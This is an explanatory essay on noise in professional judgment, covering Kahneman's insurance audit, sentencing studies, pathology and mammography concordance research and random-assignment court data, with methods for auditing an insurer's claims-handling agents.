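Kahneman became interested in noise while consulting for a large insurance company, where he tested whether people in the same role agreed in their judgments. He calls this test a "noise audit". The company's underwriting executives wrote the cases. In a 2018 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman said these were realistic examples of everyday work, such as insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters read the same file, and each set a premium. In a similar test, claims adjusters valued the same claims. Kahneman told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company assigned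 underwriters to cases "essentially at random", so any customer could have received any of these prices.

For each pair of judgments, x and y, the audit divided the difference by the average:

index = |x − y| / ((x + y)/2)

Two quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the index is 55%.

That was also the median for the underwriters, according to strategy+business, and the median for the claims adjusters was 43%. Kahneman and his co-authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts, and the median answer was 10%. Kahneman's spoken accounts differ somewhat. He put the underwriters' figure at 50% in 2018 and 52% in 2021, both close to the reported median, but in 2018 he put the adjusters' figure at 58%. The book's 43% is probably more reliable, but outsiders can't check it without the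 data.

### What 55% means as a standard deviation

The index can be converted into a standard deviation if the prices follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two random prices then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Half of all differences are smaller than 0.674 times that amount, so the median gap is 0.674 × √2 × σ, or about 0.954σ. If the median gap is 55% of the mean price, then:

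σ/μ = 0.55/0.954 ≈ 0.58

The standard deviation is therefore about 58% of the mean. The average gap is larger, about 1.13σ, because a few big differences pull it up. For the adjusters, a gap of 43% converts to a standard deviation of about 45% of the mean.

These conversions are rough, partly because the index divides each gap by the average of that pair, not by the mean of all prices. A normal distribution this wide would also make about 4% of premiums negative, which is impossible, so real prices probably have a long upper tail. If the logarithms of the prices follow a normal distribution, the same 55% implies a standard deviation of about 65% of the mean.

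Partridge and Eldridge published all 48 prison terms for the bank robbery in the Second Circuit study, and these show how inaccurate the conversion can be. The median index over every pair of judges is 40%, equivalent to the gap between sentences of 10 and 15 years. The formula converts this to a standard deviation of 42% of the mean, but the actual figure is 35%. The formula assumes a smooth distribution, but judges favor round numbers. An insurer that has all its agents' payouts should calculate the standard deviation directly.

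### What the disagreement cost the insurer

Underwriting errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose that covering a risk costs the company $12,000 on average, and that $13,100 is both the right price and the most the customer will pay. An underwriter who quotes $9,500 wins the contract, but the company loses $2,500 on it. One who quotes $16,700 loses the customer and a $1,100 profit. Across the two customers, the company loses $2,500 when it could have made $2,200, even though its average quote is right.

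strategy+business reports that one senior executive estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting in the same way, adding the business lost through excessive quotes to the losses on underpriced contracts. The answer was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. On the podcast People I (Mostly) Admire (2021), Kahneman remembered a cost of over a billion dollars a year. All we can take from this is that the executives thought the cost was very large. A proper estimate would need the right price for each risk and the chance that a customer accepts each quote, neither of which comes from a same-case audit.

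Kahneman also suggested comparing the noise with a bias of equal size, since managers find it easier to imagine the cost of a consistent error. Paying too much on a claim wastes money, he said, and paying too little risks litigation.

The podcast's host, the economist Steven Levitt, agreed that noise was costly for the insurer but doubted that it mattered as much in court. He argued that if the right sentence is five years, a defendant gains about as much from getting three as they lose from getting seven. He also imagined a shop that rounded change up or down at random, which he thought would not bother a customer. Kahneman answered that justice requires treating people in the same situation the same way, and that the shop is different because a regular customer's gains and losses even out. Kahneman's argument seems to me to apply to insurance claims too, though more to the claimant than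 to the company, because the insurer settles thousands of claims while a family with a flooded kitchen may make only one.

### What a paper case leaves out

Judges who sentence from a file don't see the defendant, and those in the national survey had only seven facts about each offender. They might have agreed more with more information. Partridge and Eldridge replied that meeting a defendant would change individual sentences without changing the spread much. A defendant who made a good impression would probably get a lighter sentence from most judges, and the meeting would be unlikely to make severe judges lenient and lenient ones severe. Clancy and colleagues pointed to earlier research in which people making sentencing and parole decisions relied on no more than about five factors. Both replies are plausible, but neither rests on a comparison of the same judges' sentences on paper and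 in court.

For the insurer, the missing step is negotiation. A customer with a cheaper offer from a competitor can push an excessive quote down, so the premiums customers paid may have varied less than the underwriters' first judgments. Negotiation would do less to correct quotes that were too low, because customers have no reason to complain about them.

Another objection is that the participants knew their decisions would have no consequences. Partridge and Eldridge took this one more seriously, since judges surely take more care when a real person may go to prison. Of the 972 responses to the first twenty cases, 37 were ambiguous or unlawful sentences. They checked whether carelessness had inflated the disagreement by looking at eight cases involving familiar crimes and at the judges with more than five years' experience, who could draw on similar sentences they had imposed. The spread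 was much the same, and the bank robber's sentences still ranged from 5 to 18 years. They concluded that any exaggeration was probably small.

Clancy and colleagues compared their results with an analysis of real sentences. Four factors ranked in the same order of importance in real bank robberies as in the invented cases, and in real frauds only age ranked differently. This suggests that the judges treated the exercise sensibly. It is weaker evidence about noise, because judges can agree on average about which facts matter most and still give very different sentences.

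Every report in the Second Circuit study carried the signature of the same fictitious probation officer, whereas real officers may describe similar facts differently. Partridge and Eldridge thought that using identical reports had probably made the disagreement among judges look smaller than it was. On the other hand, judges in the Eastern District of New York normally consulted two colleagues before sentencing, and the experiment left that step out.

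The evidence from the insurer is harder to assess because it comes from one unnamed company that has not published its data, so outsiders can't see whether a few strange cases produced the result. Kahneman defends the result by saying that the company wrote the materials and treated the audit as its own experiment, which made its executives accept the findings. That gives the executives a good reason to believe the result, but it doesn't help anyone else check it. McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* reports a second audit, at an investment firm, where analysts valued a company from the same financial statements and differed by 44% on average. The similar size of that difference gives the insurer's result some support, although the investment firm's data are not public either.

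None of these studies had a correct answer to compare the judgments with. Kahneman said on Clearer Thinking that variability can be measured without one, just as the back of a target shows the scatter of the shots, though not the bull's-eye. But the variability alone doesn't show which underwriter should change.

### Giving the same cases to agents

Auditing agents takes far less effort than auditing judges. The Second Circuit's judges each did about half a year's worth of sentencing to produce 1,442 responses in total. An insurer could get 1,500 by having ten agents each decide 30 claims five times. Repeating the claims would also let the insurer separate pattern noise from occasion noise, which neither study of judges could do. An agent restarted from its saved state would not recognise a case it had already decided, whereas a judge might remember the defendant.

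The insurer can also send a test claim through the agent's usual queue, without saying that it is a test or that other agents have the same claim. The agents must not see one another's answers. On the podcast People I (Mostly) Admire, Kahneman described a university where one reader wrote a grade on the front of an applicant's essay and passed it to the next reader. A psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back. The staff replied that they used to do that, "but there was so much disagreement." A shared claims record could influence agents in the same way if it shows one agent's proposed payout to the next.

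A paper case is much closer to the real job for an agent that only reads documents than it was for a judge. But many agents also question the claimant or look up repair costs. If the test gives them a finished file, it won't measure any disagreement that arises while they gather the facts, as happened with the single probation officer. The test should start with the claimant's first message and let each agent use its normal tools.

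The insurer should also count the claims that an agent passes to a person. In the first twenty Second Circuit cases, judges asked for more information 34 times instead of passing sentence, and the rankings left those responses out. If Ana's agent pays a claim and Ben's refers it to a supervisor, the claimant's experience depends on which agent received the claim, even though only Ana's agent produced a payout to record.

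## Same-case studies of medical diagnosis

The studies of judges and underwriters showed how much people disagreed, but not who was right. Medical researchers can often check accuracy too, because they can set a reference answer for each case, which is the diagnosis they treat as correct. Comparing diagnoses with this answer can reveal when two doctors agree but are both wrong. Some researchers also have the same doctor read a case again months later, which isolates occasion noise.

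### Breast biopsies

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 pathologists from eight US states diagnose breast tissue on microscope slides. The researchers drew 240 cases from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont and divided them into four sets of 60. Each pathologist read one set, so 27 to 30 people diagnosed each case, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. For each case, the pathologists had one slide, the woman's age and the type of biopsy. The researchers gave them no shared definitions and asked them to work as they would in their own practice.

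Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference answers. Each first diagnosed all 240 cases without seeing the original diagnoses or the other two pathologists' diagnoses, and all three agreed on 180. They then met for four full days and settled on one diagnosis for every case.

The diagnoses fall into four classes of increasing seriousness. Atypia is an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells that raises the risk of later cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of cancerous cells confined to the milk ducts, and invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding tissue.

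| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, 75.3% of the diagnoses matched the panel's. Agreement was lowest for atypia, partly because a pathologist can err in either direction. DCIS also has a class on each side but did far better, so the more important reason is probably that tissue changes gradually from benign through atypia to DCIS, and pathologists have to decide where to draw the lines. Atypia has an unclear line on both sides. The line between DCIS and invasive cancer is clearer, and only 54 of 2,097 diagnoses of DCIS slides crossed it. The panel members also found atypia harder. Before their discussions, their individual diagnoses matched the final answer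 for 80% of atypia cases, compared with 91% to 97% in the other classes.

Of the 27 pathologists who read one slide of atypia, nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. Of the 351 possible pairs of pathologists, 227 (65%) disagreed. A woman whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have unnecessary surgery or radiation, while one whose atypia goes unrecognised may miss the extra monitoring she needs.

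Errors were spread widely across pathologists and cases, so, as with the judges, a few unusual people did not cause the problem. Pathologists who read 20 or more breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The pathologists also had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong. They agreed with the panel in 63% of the cases where they wanted a second opinion and in 82% of the others.

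### Mammograms

A reference answer can also come from what later happened to the patients instead of from a panel, as in Howard (1994), *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*. Ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms, and 27 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within three years. One radiologist marked 23 of those 27 mammograms as suspicious for cancer. Another marked only ten as suspicious and called six of the 27 normal. Later diagnoses are harder to dispute than an expert's opinion, but they are still an imperfect reference. Five of the women were diagnosed more than a year after the mammogram, so some of the cancers may not have been visible when it was taken.

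Individual radiologists recommended biopsies for 9% to 31% of the women. Those who caught more cancers often also sent more healthy women for immediate tests, so the differences came at least partly from how much suspicion each required before acting.

Howard counted serious disagreements in two ways. For 25% of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy while at least one other recommended only routine follow-up. Ten radiologists form 45 pairs for each woman, and only 3% of all the pairs disagreed this sharply. The share of women with such a disagreement would tend to rise if more radiologists took part, just as the range of sentences widens with more judges, but the pairwise disagreement rate would not. An insurer with 40 agents should count pairs too, because at least two of the agents will disagree on nearly every case.

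### The same pathologist, eight months later

In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists from ten states each diagnosed 48 of 240 skin biopsies of moles and melanomas. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same glass slides again in a different order, without being told they had seen them before.

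The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for each biopsy, and for one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms between them. Many of the terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes by what a doctor would do next. An audit of agents should likewise compare decisions instead of explanations. If one agent refuses a claim because of "gradual leakage" and another refuses it because of "poor maintenance", the claimant gets the same result.

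| First diagnosis | Same pathologist repeats it | Another pathologist gives it |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% |
| All | 67% | 55% |

Pathologists therefore disagreed with themselves 33% of the time and with one another 45% of the time. The method for splitting yes-or-no disagreement also works with several classes. It attributes 33 of the 45 percentage points, almost three-quarters, to occasion noise and the other 12 to differences between pathologists. The split is approximate because not everyone took part in the second round and some pathologists may have changed their standards between rounds. But the group assigned each class about as often in both rounds,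 so its standards had not shifted much overall.

Most of the pathologists (86%) were at least moderately confident in their assessments of these lesions, yet a third of their diagnoses changed on a second reading. This makes it more plausible that some of the judges' disagreement about particular defendants was also occasion noise.

The reference answers can reveal a shared bias, which neither column of the table shows. A panel of three experienced specialists had again agreed on a class for each slide. Of the 1,342 diagnoses of slides that the panel put in class II, 331 agreed with the panel and 843 (63%) were class I. Without the panel, the researchers would have seen only that most diagnoses were of a harmless mole and that the rest varied. If the panel was right, the majority shared a bias, and making the other diagnoses match the majority would have made the results worse.

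### Treatment for the same patient

Doctors who accept the same diagnosis may still choose different treatments. *Indication Variability in Degenerative-lumbar Spine Surgery* (2018) reports a survey of 52 orthopaedic surgeons and 50 neurosurgeons in the United States, France, Spain and Germany. Each surgeon read the same five written cases, or vignettes, and chose from a list of treatments. Agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.13 for the orthopaedic surgeons and 0.04 for the neurosurgeons.

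Nationality explained some of the differences. For two patients with a narrowed spinal canal, US surgeons mostly proposed decompression, which relieves pressure on the nerves. European surgeons were more divided and more often proposed fusion, which joins vertebrae. But agreement within countries was also low, with kappa below 0.13, and surgeons in all four countries were deeply divided over how to treat a spinal curvature that develops with age.

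A kappa near zero could arise if the surgeons favored the same few operations for all five patients, so it doesn't mean that they chose at random. Cleveland Clinic's *Spine Surgeon Survey Finds Disagreement on Treatment Choices* expresses the disagreement more simply: two randomly chosen US surgeons would disagree about one patient's treatment 69% of the time. *Prescription Patterns for Pulmonary Vasodilators in the Treatment of Pulmonary Hypertension* found low agreement outside surgery too, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.12 when 76 clinicians decided how many drugs to give six patients with high blood pressure in the lungs.

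None of these surveys could count errors, because the specialists had no agreed right answer. An opinion article, AO Foundation's *Understanding decision‑making variability in spine surgery*, argues that surgeons differ because they weigh pain, scans, risk and the patient's expectations differently, and that all of these considerations are reasonable. That is a good argument against declaring one operation correct, but the disagreement can still do harm, since a patient with the symptoms in a vignette would get a different operation from a different surgeon.

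### How the choice of cases changes the result

The level of disagreement in a test depends heavily on its case mix, the share of each kind of case. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, describes a survey of studies of how often pathologists mistook benign breast tissue for DCIS. The error rate was at most 3.2% in studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, up to 9.6% in studies that had added difficult or abnormal cases, and up to 34.5% in studies of cases that doctors had sent for a second opinion. The lowest rate in every group was zero, so case mix alone doesn't determine the result.

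Experienced readers may seem to have no common standard when every case in a set is borderline. In *Arbitration of round masses*, Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013) took 36 mammograms from a screening centre's arbitration sessions, where experienced readers decide whether to call a woman back for more tests. Six pairs of readers judged all 36 again. One pair would have recalled 39% of the women and another 81%.

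In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed mammograms from the everyday screening of 401,682 women in England, each read independently by two people. The readers agreed on whether to recall 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% at later ones. Fewer than 2% of these women had cancer, compared with 18% in Howard's test.

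The high agreement in England comes mostly from easy cases. At later screenings, both readers cleared 299,187 of the 315,395 women. At least one reader wanted to recall the other 16,208, but both wanted to recall only 7,488 (46%) of them. A manager who saw only the 97.2% agreement rate would not know that the readers disagreed about more than half of those 16,208 women. Kappa would not have helped the manager compare the two kinds of appointment either, since it was 0.62 for both.

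### Reweighting a test to match everyday work

Researchers can include many difficult cases and still estimate everyday performance if they weight each class by its frequency in practice. Elmore and colleagues did this for the skin biopsies, using 18,715 diagnoses from a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest.

| Panel's class | Share of the test | Share in practice | Agreement with the panel |
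|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.4% | 83.1% | 92.2% |
| II | 15.0% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| III | 25.0% | 4.5% | 40.4% |
| IV | 24.2% | 2.2% | 42.8% |
| V | 25.4% | 1.9% | 72.1% |

In the test, 4,675 of 8,976 diagnoses matched the panel's, or 52.1%. Multiplying each class's agreement by its share in practice gives a much higher figure:

0.831 × 92.2% + 0.083 × 24.7% + 0.045 × 40.4% + 0.022 × 42.8% + 0.019 × 72.1% = 82.8%

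Reweighting also changes the balance between underestimates and overestimates. In the test, about 42% of diagnoses were less serious than the panel's and 6% were more serious. The estimates for practice are 9.2% and 8.0%. Errors on class I lesions are always overestimates and errors on class V lesions are always underestimates, so a test with many serious cases will overstate how often pathologists underestimate disease in practice.

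The estimate of 82.8% could be too low or too high. More than nine-tenths of it comes from class I, which had only 25 slides in the test. If everyday benign moles are easier to diagnose than those 25, true agreement is higher. The estimate also depends on each class's share of cases in practice, which comes from ordinary pathologists' diagnoses that the panel never checked. If those pathologists often put class II lesions in class I, as the participants did, class II's true share is above 8.3% and true agreement is lower.

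Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel would confirm 92% of everyday class I diagnoses but only 26% of class II and 35% of class III diagnoses. Even a correct overall average would not show patients with class II or III diagnoses how much less likely a panel is to confirm theirs.

### When the experts may be wrong

All these error rates are measured against the diagnoses of panel members, who can also be wrong. Before discussion, the breast panel was unanimous on only three-quarters of the cases. Its members' first diagnoses matched the final ones 90.3% of the time, but this figure overstates their accuracy because they wrote the final answers themselves. They also chose the slide that best represented their diagnosis in each case, which probably made it easier for others to agree with them. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications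 predict patient outcomes any better than the participants' do.

The researchers' main defence was to change the reference and see whether the results changed. In 17 cases in the breast study, the panel had at first been divided and its final answer differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' answer instead, or leaving those cases out, made little difference. In the skin study, the researchers tried the most common diagnosis among specially trained participants, and then the most common among all participants. No other single answer per slide could match more of the diagnoses than this second reference, but more than 40% of the diagnoses in classes II, III and IV still disagreed with it.

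The disagreement rate also gives a minimum error rate that doesn't depend on a panel's answers. If each case has one correct answer, at least one member of every disagreeing pair is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. The skin pathologists disagreed with one another 45% of the time, so at least 23% of their diagnoses were wrong. Judged against the panel's answers, 48% were wrong. The disagreement rate is enough to show that there was a serious problem, but the panel is needed to support the higher number and to identify which diagnoses were wrong.

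### Choosing claims for an audit of agents

If an insurer picks 100 claims at random for its audit, its agents will probably settle most of them in much the same way. Suppose 10% of its claims are borderline, perhaps because receipts are missing or a leak may have been slow. Two agents disagree on whether to pay in 4% of ordinary claims and 40% of borderline ones. A random sample would contain only about ten borderline claims, too few to measure the 40% rate well. The insurer should therefore include borderline claims on purpose, for example by testing 50 of each kind.

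The overall disagreement in that test would be 22%, halfway between 4% and 40%. The rate in daily work is much lower:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%

A test with only ordinary claims would have shown 4% disagreement. The agents are the same in all three calculations, so an overall rate means little without the case mix. The audit should report the rates for ordinary claims (4%) and borderline claims (40%) separately, and then the overall rate (7.6%). In this example, borderline claims are a tenth of the claims but account for more than half of the disagreement.

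The insurer has to define "borderline" before the test, using a written rule or the judgment of experienced claims handlers. If it called a claim borderline whenever the agents disagreed, the agents would agree on every ordinary claim by definition. It should use the same standard to count borderline claims in its recent files, to avoid the mismatch between the panel's classes and the health plan's.

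For some claims, the insurer can defend a reference answer because the policy clearly covers the damage and an invoice gives the cost. For less obvious claims, the insurer could follow the breast panel's method and ask several experienced handlers who built none of the agents to decide independently and then discuss their differences. They should do both before seeing any agent's answer. The agents' own majority answer would be a poor substitute, because agents on one base model may share an error.

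If the handlers still disagree after discussion, the insurer should report how much the agents disagree on that claim and leave the claim out of the error rate. For instance, the deduction for an eight-year-old floor has no correct amount until the company makes a rule.

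## What court records show when cases are assigned at random

The judges in the sentencing experiments knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers. Court records contain real sentences, but each defendant has only one judge, so a researcher can't see what a second judge would have done. Random assignment partly makes up for this. In many federal courthouses, the clerk assigns each new criminal case to a judge at random. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes clerks who drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark, or pulled envelopes from a spinning hopper. Many courts began using software to assign cases in the 1990s.

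When enough cases are assigned at random, every judge in a courthouse should have a similar mix of crimes and defendants. If one judge's sentences still average much longer than a colleague's, the difference most likely comes from the judges rather than the cases. Comparing these averages therefore measures level noise, the variation in judges' average severity, and can be done from good records without an experiment.

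### How much of a difference is chance

A lottery never makes caseloads exactly equal. One judge will happen to get more armed robbers, and that judge's average sentence will rise. The spread between judges' averages therefore includes some chance variation, which the researcher has to subtract:

true variance between judges = observed variance of their averages − average sampling variance

Suppose an insurer sends each new claim to an agent that its software picks at random. Each agent has decided 100 claims, and together they have approved 60%. The sampling variance of an approval rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the approval rate and n is the number of claims:

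0.6 × 0.4/100 = 0.0024, so the standard deviation from chance alone is √0.0024 = 4.9 percentage points

If the agents' actual approval rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, then:

true variance = 8² − 4.9² = 64 − 24 = 40, so level noise is √40 = 6.3 points

Without the subtraction, the insurer would overstate level noise by about a quarter. It could also reduce this error by waiting for more data, since chance contributes only 1.5 points with 1,000 claims per agent.

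Adding more claims per agent can't make up for having few agents. With ten agents and 100 claims each, a 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 2.5 to 14 points, and with 40 agents it narrows to about 4 to 9.

The gap between the most lenient and the strictest agent is especially misleading. Ten identical agents with 100 claims each would show a gap of about 15 points on average, and 30 identical agents would show about 20. A manager who saw approval rates from 52% to 67% might ask the builders of the two extreme agents to explain a difference that came from the random assignment of claims.

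Chance mattered just as much in the court data. Anderson and colleagues calculated that in 1986–87 the average sentences of two judges in the same office differed by about 31% of the office's mean. They then gave each judge a random selection of that office's sentences, so that no judge was truly harsher than another, and the gap was still about 24%. Subtracting the squares, as for the agents, leaves about 19%. Their full statistical model, which allows for the many defendants who receive no prison time, gives 17%.

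### Before and after the sentencing guidelines

Federal sentencing guidelines that sharply limited judges' choices took effect in November 1987. A judge scored the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record, then used the scores to find a sentencing range in a table of 258 boxes. The longest sentence in a range was only about 25% above the shortest, and judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons. Congress wanted similar defendants to receive similar sentences, and two studies published in 1999 used random assignment to test whether the guidelines achieved this.

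Anderson and colleagues analysed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months, because the lottery assigns cases before anyone knows which will end in a conviction. If they had kept only convictions, a judge who dismissed many weak cases could have been left with more serious cases than other judges. They also picked one defendant at random from each case, since defendants in the same case share a judge.

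*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) compares convictions from 1984–85 with convictions from 1994–95 in 41 cities. In nine of those cities, at least three judges served in both periods, which allowed a separate comparison of the same 42 judges. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback measured the share of the variance in sentences that differences between judges explain, and converted it into months by multiplying it by the total variance and taking the square root.

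| Comparison | Before the guidelines | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: expected gap between two judges' averages | 17%, or 4.9 months | 11%, or 3.9 months |
| Hofer and colleagues, same judges: share of variance | 2.32%, or 7.9 months | 1.24%, or 7.6 months |
| Hofer and colleagues, all 41 cities: share of variance | 2.40%, or 8.9 months | 1.64%, or 9.7 months |

Hofer and colleagues conclude that the guidelines had modest success, but their own figures in months hardly support this. Among the same judges, the judges' share of the variance fell by almost half, while their effect in months barely changed. This implies that the standard deviation of all sentences rose from about 52 months to about 68. The judges' share fell mostly because the total variation grew. In the same way, a wider range of claims can raise an agent's reliability coefficient without improving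 the agent.

The judge's share of the variance also includes some chance variation, which grows when each judge has fewer cases. When Hofer and colleagues analysed each type of crime separately, the judge's share before the guidelines was largest for firearms offences, at 18%, but that result was not statistically significant. They treat the larger shares for single crimes as evidence that overall averages hide disagreement. That is probably true, but the smaller samples would have raised the shares anyway.

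Anderson and colleagues provide better evidence of a real reduction. They allowed for chance and found that the gap fell in months as well as in percentages. It narrowed by about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. The guidelines may not have caused all of the reduction. Congress had set mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 didn't fall under the guidelines, partly because the guidelines applied only to crimes committed after they took effect.

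### What happened when judges regained their discretion

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the sentencing guidelines were only advisory. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, made it easier for judges to depart from them. If the guidelines had been keeping judges' sentences similar, the differences between judges should have grown again after these rulings.

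Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, studied more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009. Before *Booker*, a defendant assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months in prison. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

An earlier study by Ryan Scott found a similar change among ten judges in the Boston courthouse. As Yang summarises it, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average gap between lenient and harsh judges' sentences grew to more than two years. Some judges still sentenced below the guideline range in around 16% of cases, about as often as before, while others did so in as many as 53%. Ten judges are too few to represent the country, but Yang's national data show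 a similar change.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares judges' sentencing with the average for their city in 30 major cities. It reports that differences between judges grew more slowly after 2011 but generally persisted, even within the same courthouse.

Judges' average sentences moved closer together when the guidelines were binding and apart again after *Booker* made them advisory. This reversal makes the guidelines a more plausible cause of the earlier reduction. Mandatory minimums can't easily explain both changes, since *Booker* left them in force.

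### Comparing judges in one courthouse

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, compares individual judges' sentences in *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*. The study covers 371,826 defendants sentenced between the 2007 and 2011 fiscal years. It uses each judge's median sentence because a few very long sentences can distort an average. The judges' medians differed by a statistically significant amount in 95 of 154 courthouses, or 62%. If all the judges had been equally severe, about eight courthouses would have shown such a difference by chance.

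TRAC points out that a statistically significant difference isn't necessarily large, because with hundreds of defendants per judge even a small gap can pass the test. The test may also overstate significance because it treats each defendant as an independent draw, and ten members of a drug ring who appear before the same judge are not independent. An insurer would have the same problem if it sent all the claims from one flooded apartment block to one agent, and should then treat the block as a single draw when it calculates sampling variance.

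TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* measures differences in sentencing among 873 judges between 2016 and 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the judges' highest and lowest median sentences were at least 16 months apart. In seven, they were identical. Among large courthouses, Philadelphia had the widest range and Miami the narrowest.

| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median | Highest median |
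|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 months | 64 months |
| Manhattan | 33 | 0 months | 45 months |
| San Francisco | 10 | 18 months | 41.5 months |
| Miami | 12 | 21 months | 37 months |

A median of zero means that at least half of that judge's defendants received no prison time. According to TRAC, the ranges in Philadelphia and Manhattan don't come from one unusual judge, because the other judges' medians are spread between the extremes. The ranges include chance variation, and the comparison included judges with as few as 50 defendants. The ranges therefore overstate how much the judges really differ, but they are useful for identifying courthouses that deserve a closer look.

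### Were the caseloads comparable?

All these studies depend on cases being assigned at random, and often they aren't. Semi-retired senior judges, for example, may have some choice over which cases they hear. When TRAC left them out of its first study, the share of courthouses with significant differences fell from 62% to 56%. This drop is small, so their choices can't account for most of the result.

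Anderson and colleagues were stricter, checking for each six-month period whether the judges in an office had similar proportions of drug crimes, violent and weapons crimes, fraud and other offences. They excluded 23 offices where the proportions differed too often. According to court clerks or earlier interviews, four of these offices did not assign cases at random. Only three of the 13 districts from three earlier studies passed this check.

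Yang makes a similar complaint about the Sentencing Commission's 2012 report, which found growing differences between judges after *Booker*. The Commission included all 94 federal districts, although some don't assign cases at random, and didn't adjust for differences between the judges' caseloads. Yang therefore calls its findings "only suggestive".

Even a good check can miss differences between cases in the same category. Two judges can each have 30% drug cases while one gets the street dealers and the other gets the importers. An insurer should check the type, size and location of the claims that each agent receives, and also how the software assigns them. If the system sends a claim to another agent whenever the first one is slow, an agent that takes longer over complicated claims will end up with an easier caseload.

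### Equal averages can hide disagreement

Comparing judges' averages misses pattern noise, because judges with the same average can still disagree about particular defendants. Hofer and colleagues call the difference between averages the "tip of the iceberg". Their data, like the Second Circuit study, suggest that judges disagree more about particular cases than about overall severity. Among the same judges before the guidelines, differences in how they treated particular types of crime explained 5.2% of the variance, while differences in general severity explained 2.3%. Hofer and colleagues also cite an analysis of Northern California in which general severity explained 2.3% and judges' reactions to particular kinds of case explained another 9%.

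Under the guidelines, the share for types of crime rose to 6.9% among the same judges but fell from 6.0% to 4.8% across all 41 cities, so we can't tell whether the guidelines reduced pattern noise. Even a clear result would cover only the pattern noise tied to a recorded category, such as fraud or robbery. If two judges would react differently to a defendant's apology, the records won't show it, because only one of them hears the apology.

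### When other people adapt to the rule

A rule that limits one person's choices can give someone else more influence. Under the guidelines, a sentence depended heavily on the charges and on facts such as the quantity of drugs. Prosecutors chose the charges, and an undercover officer could often choose how much to buy. Prosecutors also decided whether to ask for a shorter sentence for a defendant who had helped them. Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994 judges granted such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

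Hofer and colleagues cite research in ten districts which estimated that in about 20% to 35% of guilty pleas, plea bargaining produced a sentence other than the one the guidelines required. If lenient and strict prosecutors appear before every judge equally often, their differences average out and don't show up in the judges' figures. A defendant's sentence could then come to depend less on the judge and more on the prosecutor, and a study of judges would show only the reduced differences between judges. In some cities each prosecutor works with one judge, so researchers can mistake the prosecutor's leniency for the judge's.

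People who submit claims can adapt too. If the insurer makes all its agents accept photographs for losses up to $500, a helpful branch employee may split an $800 loss into two claims. The agents' approval rates would move closer together, but a customer's payout would now depend on which employee filled in the form. The insurer should watch for changes in the claims that reach its agents, such as a sudden cluster just below $500.

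### Random routing

The court method doesn't work on most logs of custom agents, because builders choose which cases their agents handle. Ana may use hers for quick kitchen leaks and settle the difficult claims herself, which would raise her agent's approval rate.

The insurer can fix this by assigning claims at random itself. For each kind of claim, it lists the eligible agents, leaving out, for example, an agent that can't read Spanish when the claim is in Spanish. The software then picks one eligible agent at random and records the claim, the list and the agent picked. The insurer should compare only agents that were eligible for the same claims, just as the court studies compare judges within one office or city. If it worries about losing useful specialisation, it can assign only a fifth of its claims this way and analyse those separately.

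The insurer should count each claim under the agent the software randomly assigned it to, even if a person or another agent later took over. Otherwise an agent that hands off every doubtful claim will seem to approve almost everything. Anderson and colleagues kept dismissed cases in each judge's average for a similar reason.

Random routing lets each agent do the whole job, including asking the claimant questions, and requires no extra work from the agents. But it can't show how much two agents disagree about one claim.

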